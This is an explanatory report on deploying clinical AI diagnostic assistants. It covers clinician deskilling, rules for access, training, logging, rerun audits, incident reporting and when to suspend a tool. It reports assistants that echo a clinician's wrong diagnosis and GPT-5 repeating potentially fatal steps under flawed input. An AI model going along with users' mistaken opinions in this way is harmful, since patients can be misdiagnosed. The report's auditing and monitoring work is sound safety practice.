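Relying on AI can cause experienced clinicians to lose a skill and may prevent trainees from acquiring it. The best-known evidence of loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez reports that endoscopists working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs confirmation.

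AI can still be worth using in colonoscopy. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% while in use. A loss of unaided skill causes harm when the software is unavailable or misses something the endoscopist would once have seen.

A hospital can check whether an experienced clinician has lost skill by comparing their unaided results from before and after AI arrived. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each period. Few clinicians do that many without AI, so the hospital would have to pool results across its staff.

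A trainee who has always worked with an assistant has no earlier unaided results for comparison. The trainee's assisted scores may rise every year while unaided ability stays the same, and those scores would not show the difference. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign trainees to months of work with or without the assistant, then compare their unaided performance on the same cases. Neither student experiment did this. Vicente's experiment shows that novices can acquire a wrong rule, and He's experiment shows that they can learn faster, but both concern recognising patterns in images rather than diagnosing patients.

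Lost skills and skills never learned may also need different remedies. An endoscopist whose detection rate has fallen might recover through regular sessions with the software off. A resident who has never learned to build a differential diagnosis needs to be taught how, and switching off the assistant without that teaching would leave the patient with an unprepared doctor.

### Rules for access

A hospital can grant access by grade, by test, by type of case or in stages. None of the studies described here compares these rules, so the choice rests on what each would miss:

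| Rule | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By grade | Simple to run and explain | Grade is a poor guide to experience with the case at hand |
| By test on planted errors | Measures whether the clinician catches wrong advice | A short test is unreliable, and a pass applies only to similar cases |
| By type of case | Limits use to cases where the assistant and clinician are both strong | Nobody knows the true type of case at the start |
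| In stages | Allows practice before independent use | Needs supervisors' time |

A rule based on grade would have let the practitioner in the HSSIB investigation, an experienced nurse who was new to emergency care, use an assistant unsupervised. It would also bar some juniors who handle bad advice well.

A test on planted errors is fairer if it includes more of them. A trainee who accepts half of all wrong advice has a 25% chance of catching both errors in a test with two. With ten errors and a pass mark of eight, that trainee passes only about 5% of the time, while someone who catches 90% of errors passes 93% of the time. But if one case in five contains an error, a test with ten errors needs 50 cases. At five minutes each, they would take over four hours, which a hospital could spread over several weeks. To pass, the trainee should also have to accept most of the correct advice.

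Rules that limit the assistant to certain types of case have to be based on the patient's complaint, since the diagnosis isn't known yet. A rule allowing it only for strained muscles would let the resident use it for the man with a dissection. Banning it for chest pain would prevent that, but it would also rule out the assistant in a case where it might have suggested dissection. A ban may also be hard to enforce, because the resident can use a chatbot on a phone.

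The most sensible arrangement is probably to combine stages with tests:

1. The trainee practises on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some with wrong advice.
2. The trainee uses the assistant on real patients, and a senior clinician reviews each case before anyone acts on it.
3. After passing a test for a complaint such as chest pain, the trainee uses the assistant for it without routine review.

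The escalation rules should still apply at the last stage, because a trainee can pass the chest pain test without having seen an aortic dissection. The hospital should repeat the test in a shorter form when it changes the model, since the new model may make different mistakes.

### Teaching trainees to use it

The published advice on teaching consists mostly of proposals. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, reviewed 53 studies and recommend phased adoption, answers based on the hospital's own protocols, and oversight by teachers. They describe several uses that keep the LLM away from real patients:

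- Writing practice cases about rare emergencies that a trainee may not meet on shift.
- Playing a patient, so that the trainee can practise taking a history.
- Turning a supervisor's brief comments on a trainee's work into organised feedback.

The evidence for simulated cases comes largely from pilots and proof-of-concept studies. Fan and colleagues recommend judging such teaching by whether trainees' reasoning improves, for example in simulations or a supervisor's structured observations, and not only by whether trainees liked it. They also suggest checking how much extra editing it creates for teachers. Their review excluded studies of routine decision support with no educational purpose, so it gives little guidance on supervising a resident who uses an assistant with a real patient.

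Simulated patients are well suited to teaching residents about aortic dissection. The resident needs to learn to ask how the pain began and to measure blood pressure in both arms, and a simulated patient can avoid mentioning the tearing pain until asked about it. A teacher should check the case first, because Fan and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots left out essential details of resuscitation guidelines or gave potentially harmful advice.

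Teaching trainees about bias probably won't be enough. Sánchez cites research suggesting that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. A resident who understands automation bias but doesn't know that aortic dissection can cause a difference in blood pressure between the arms has no reason to doubt an assistant's diagnosis of heart attack.

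Sánchez describes good reliance as forming a hypothesis before consulting the AI, treating its output as one piece of evidence and checking any disagreement. This is a useful habit to teach, though Sánchez's framework is conceptual. If the assistant has echoed the resident, however, there is no disagreement to check, so supervisors should sometimes ask about cases where the two agreed.

A supervisor could discuss the dissection case in the order a senior uses to review an escalated case, starting with the findings and ending with the assistant's answer. Here, though, the resident would do the reasoning, by saying which findings nobody checked, what else could kill this patient and which finding would distinguish that cause from a heart attack. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence. A hospital could randomly assign residents to it or to ordinary case discussion, then give both groups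 new cases a month later, some with wrong advice from the assistant and some without the assistant.

The two student experiments suggest how to arrange the practice cases. In He's experiment, students improved when they worked alongside the AI and then alone, so each session should end with unaided cases. In Vicente's experiment, students never learned which answers were wrong, so the trainee should see the confirmed diagnosis after each case. If the hospital's tests have shown that the assistant regularly misdiagnoses a certain type of patient, the teacher should include several such cases and explain the error before the trainee starts making it too.

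## Monitoring the assistant in use and tracing harm to its cause

Teachers can warn residents only about errors that the hospital has already found. Some errors don't appear until the assistant is in use, and the hospital's usual measures are likely to miss those that the clinician and the assistant both make.

### Why a shared error looks like success

A hospital can easily count how often clinicians consult the assistant, agree with it, override it or dismiss its alerts. In the dissection case, all of these counts look fine because the resident used the assistant, ended up agreeing with it, overrode nothing and had no alert to dismiss.

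Agreement is the most misleading of these measures. In the earlier example of 200 consultations, the sealed assistant agreed with the clinicians in 159 cases (80%), while the one that saw their answers first agreed in 183 (92%) but missed twice as many errors. Amoei and colleagues advise reviewers not to aim for maximum agreement, since the clinician and the assistant can agree when both are wrong. Reviewing only alerts, as the Kenyan panel did, misses the shared errors that triggered none.

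Some problems show up only in a log of the assistant's use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol for recording every use of a medical AI system. One of its four trial sites was an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model called BEACON predicts organ failure. In patients whose condition worsened within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the low estimate as a sign that the patient was stable, when it partly reflected the lack of a recent blood test. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it left out the times when key measurements were missing.

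### What to log

To work out where an error came from, an investigator needs to know what the clinician thought, what the model received and what happened afterwards.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first diagnosis, plan and confidence, saved before the assistant's answer appears | Whether the clinician's view changed after seeing the answer |
| The exact text the model received, including its standing instructions and anything the software took from the patient's record | Which findings were missing and which opinions went in |
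| The model version, reasoning level and other settings | How to repeat the case under the same conditions |
| Every answer and alert on the screen, with times | What the clinician had seen before acting |
| Later edits to the note, and the tests and drugs ordered | What the clinician did next |
| The final diagnosis and the evidence for it | Who was wrong |

MedLog's nine fields cover most of this table, but none is for the clinician's own first answer. If the clinician typed that answer into the assistant, it will be among the inputs, but the hospital has to add a field for a sealed answer because it never reaches the model. MedLog lets staff add outcomes later, which is useful when a scan or a post-mortem settles the diagnosis days afterwards.

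To protect privacy, MedLog can store a reference to the patient's data instead of a copy. The reference then has to point to the version of the note that the model read. Otherwise, if a resident adds "tearing pain" to the note after the scan, it will look as if the assistant had that information all along.

The clinician's first answer also helps in interpreting later edits. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that, in the review of Kenyan records described earlier, 67 of the harmful recommendations found in 115 encounters reached the final notes. That count alone doesn't show whether clinicians took these ideas from the assistant or had already thought of them.

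*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking each output to the decisions it influences, so that reviewers can assess how much people relied on it and trace errors. Timing alone is weak evidence of such a link. In Bern, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the clinicians and the model may both have detected that the patient was getting worse.

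Errors are easier to trace in a system that works in separate steps. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes TRACE, which went into use in June 2026 and lets its developers trace each mistake to the step where it occurred, such as translation. TRACE seems to lose little accuracy by working this way. It caught 81% of the emergencies in a test set, compared with 84% for the best alternative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assistant that produces a differential diagnosis in a single answer has no steps to inspect, so the hospital has to find the cause of an error by experiment.

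### Rerunning cases without the clinician's hypothesis

The experiment repeats a real case without the clinician's opinion to see whether the answer changes:

1. Draw a random sample of cases, including ones where the clinician and the assistant agreed.
2. Copy the logged input and remove the clinician's diagnosis, plan and arguments. A second person checks that no opinion remains and that every finding is still there.
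3. Run the original input and the stripped input 20 times each, with the same model version and settings.
4. If somebody else recorded a finding that the clinician left out, add it to the stripped input and run that version 20 times too.
5. Compare the answers with the confirmed diagnosis and with the clinician's first answer.

The original input needs rerunning too, because otherwise a difference between the logged answer and the new ones could be chance.

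Suppose that the man with the dissection eventually gets a CT scan, and that a senior doctor wrote down the tearing pain before the scan. With invented results, the audit might look like this:

| Input | Dissection on the list | Dissection first |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the resident sent, including the objection that dissection is rare | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Only the findings the resident entered | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
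| Those findings plus the tearing pain and the left-arm blood pressure | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The resident's input caused the error in two ways. The resident's opinion and objection took dissection off the list in 11 of the 20 runs, and the findings missing from the input kept it out of first place. Sealing the first answers would have prevented only the first problem, though the intake check might have prevented the second.

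If dissection had appeared in only two of 20 answers even in the last row, the resident would not have contributed to the assistant's error. The hospital should then look for the same failure in other patients with chest pain and report it to the assistant's maker. If dissection had appeared in 18 of 20 answers in the first row, the resident would have happened to see one of the few answers that omitted it, which is a reason to generate several answers for each case.

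The reruns explain the assistant's answer, and the resident's first diagnosis helps explain the final decision. A resident might first write "dissection" and then change it to "heart attack" after reading the assistant's list. If the assistant makes the same mistake when rerun on complete findings without the resident's opinion, the assistant introduced the error and the resident accepted it.

Hindsight can bias the fourth step. Once everyone knows about the dissection, the patient or the resident may remember the pain as more sudden or tearing than anyone thought at the time. The auditors should therefore add only findings recorded before the diagnosis. If the nurse's left-arm reading was the only such finding, the audit would probably understate the effect of the omissions.

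The hospital also has to rerun cases before the model changes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. Commercial LLMs change too, and a rerun on a newer version can't show what the old one would have done.

No hospital appears to have published results from a rerun audit like this on an assistant in use, so the audit is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that it reduces harm. The closest design is the steering test by Lopez and colleagues, which used published cases and mostly constructed opinions.

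It would at least be cheap to run. At the GPT-5 price used earlier (5.4 cents an answer), 60 answers cost $3.24 per case, or $972 for 300 cases. Most of the expense would be clinicians' time confirming diagnoses and reading answers.

### How many cases to review

Suppose that reviewers check 300 random cases and find no unsafe output. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

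so a rate of about 1% is still just compatible with a clean audit. In a hospital with 20,000 consultations a year, that would be 200 unsafe outputs. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of unsafe outputs, the upper limit rises to about 1.25%, or 250 a year. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean reviews, even with perfect reviewers.

Comparing junior and senior users takes many more cases than checking a single overall rate. These are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in how often they act on an unsafe output, using the usual 5% significance level:

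| Rate among seniors | Rate among juniors | Cases from each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 860 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 | 1,540 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 4,600 |

The last row needs about 4,600 cases, roughly 15 times as many as the audit of 300. Even that is too few if many cases come from the same clinicians. With 20 cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.05 between cases from the same clinician, the formula used earlier for repeated runs multiplies the total by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 9,000. A hospital that can't review that many can give juniors and seniors the same test cases with planted errors, since far more of those cases are informative. It should record each clinician's experience with the complaint as well as their grade.

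#### Sampling the cases where everyone agreed

Auditing only disputed cases finds more errors per review but can miss most of the errors. If the earlier example of the assistant that saw the clinician's answer is scaled up to 10,000 consultations, the assistant and clinician disagree in 850, and the clinician's diagnosis is wrong in 400 of these. They agree in the other 9,150, which contain 600 wrong diagnoses that the audit would miss.

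Now suppose that the hospital reviews 150 cases of each kind and finds 71 errors among the disputed cases and ten among the agreed ones. It can't simply add these up, because 81 errors in 300 cases would suggest an error rate of 27%. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

850 × 71/150 + 9,150 × 10/150 = 402 + 610 = 1,012 errors

That is about 10%, which is correct. The estimate for cases where the two agreed is the least certain. Ten errors in 150 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 11.8%, or roughly 340 to 1,080 errors, so the hospital should use most of any additional reviews on those cases.

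Amoei and colleagues recommend directing routine oversight at cases with warning signs, such as a rare presentation or an answer that changes between runs, instead of at a fixed percentage of cases. They also recommend counting shared errors again on samples from practice. A hospital that adopted only the first recommendation would miss shared errors in cases that look ordinary.

Cases in which the clinician and the assistant agree also need longer follow-up. A disagreement often leads to a scan or a senior's opinion, which settles the diagnosis. When a resident and an assistant agree that a man has a strained muscle, he may go home with no further tests, and his record will show a strained muscle even if that is wrong. The reviewers should check whether sampled patients returned, entered another hospital or died within the next month.

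### How harm gets reported

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. The reports can't provide a rate of harm because nobody knows how often clinicians used the devices. They also rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by hardware faults or by how people used the device. A diagnostic assistant that isn't a medical device under US law may not appear in such reports.

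Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports about medicines and devices. In May 2026, the Health Service Journal searched the scheme's reporting site for 23 registered suppliers of software that writes notes from consultations and found only three, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). The regulator has since added the rest. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that HSSIB is investigating this kind of software and has seen signs that routes for reporting AI incidents aren't yet mature enough to reveal new risks.

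In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network explicitly to AI errors and near misses. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders in safety, risk and related roles. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether any errors had occurred. About 9%, or 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision. These figures rely on leaders' recollections of errors that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many went undetected.

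#### The missing incident

No published incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a clinician's error and a diagnostic assistant's answer together harmed a patient. Coroners' reports or confidential hospital investigations may describe one.

The closest case involves a documentation tool. In 2025, a man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. The newsletter rationals reports in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* that an AI tool called Annie had summarised his hospital visit for severe tonsillitis as probable angina and added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. A staff member noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original version. A nurse and the patient found the mistake the next day, in notes clearly marked as AI-generated. An NHS representative called it "a one-off case of human error". The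 staff member did make a mistake, but a database that recorded only that explanation would omit the AI's part.

Incidents involving patients are easier to find. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes an Irish man who delayed seeing a doctor about a sore throat after ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely. He had late-stage oesophageal cancer. He knew what he had asked ChatGPT and what it had answered. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, lists databases that collect such stories but points out that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents.

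A report about the dissection case would probably describe a resident who missed a diagnosis. The resident might not mention the assistant, because it seemed only to confirm what he or she already thought. A colleague who reads the record later won't see the assistant's answer unless the software saved it there, and even then can't tell from the text that the assistant copied the diagnosis of heart attack from the resident.

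The reporting form can help trace harm to its cause. Hose classifies generative AI errors as input-stage or output-stage, and the dissection case would need a code for each. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that a report include the product and version, the state of the input, the output, the user's response, what happened next and how severe the harm was. For this kind of failure, the form should also record what the clinician thought before seeing the assistant's answer and whether the assistant had received that opinion.

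Every investigation of a seriously delayed or missed diagnosis should then check the assistant's log, even if nobody has mentioned AI. Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* notes that if a case reaches an inquest, the coroner may need expert evidence on how the assistant's output informed the clinician's judgement. The expert could work from the log and a rerun of the case.

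### When to suspend the assistant

A hospital should decide in advance what would make it restrict or switch off the assistant. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list signals and responses but set no numerical limits, which they say depend on the setting, and nobody has tested their scheme prospectively. Amoei and colleagues recommend naming people who can pause the tool and requiring a new audit after any important change of version or safety signal. A reasonable set of rules would be:

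| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers serious harm, and the assistant's answer may have contributed | Suspends it for that complaint the same day and reruns the case |
| Reruns on complete findings repeatedly miss the same dangerous diagnosis | Suspends it for that complaint until a corrected version passes |
| The model changes without notice, or logging stops | Suspends it for all patients until testing or logging is back in place |
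| Clinicians' wrong opinions remove the right diagnosis more often than the agreed limit allows | Keeps opinions out of the input, or suspends it if the software can't do that |
| The assistant catches a smaller share of clinicians' errors than before | Adds senior review and repeats the audit of shared errors |

The last rule is needed because an update can make an assistant more accurate but less useful as a check. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, the assistant was wrong in 15 of 100 cases and caught 12 of the clinician's 20 errors. Suppose a new version is wrong in 12 cases, and the clinician is also wrong in ten of them. The assistant's accuracy has risen from 85% to 88%, but it now catches only ten of the clinician's errors.

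A single serious event should be enough to suspend the assistant temporarily, because waiting for audits to show a rise in the overall rate of unsafe outputs would be too slow. If the hospital tolerates a rate of 1%, it expects three unsafe outputs in an audit of 300 outputs. Suspending the assistant at seven would cause a false alarm in about 3% of audits. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, an audit would find seven or more only 39% of the time, and even at 3%, about one audit in five would find fewer than seven.

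Suspending the assistant also has drawbacks, because it corrects mistakes too. If the problem is confined to chest pain, there is no benefit in switching it off for asthma. The hospital can run it in shadow mode for the affected complaint, so that logging and testing continue. Seniors will need to cover more of those cases in the meantime, and the hospital should arrange this in advance.

Before switching the assistant back on, the hospital has to test the fix against the failure that caused the suspension. Lopez and colleagues found that warning GPT-5 about the clinician's reasoning restored the diagnoses that flawed input had caused it to drop. But the warnings did not reliably reduce the number of potentially fatal steps it repeated. Of 27 such steps, GPT-5 repeated 11 at least once without a warning and between ten and 14 with one, depending on the wording. If a hospital suspended the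 assistant for endorsing the blood thinner and then checked only whether dissection was back on the list of diagnoses, it could restart an assistant that still endorsed the drug.
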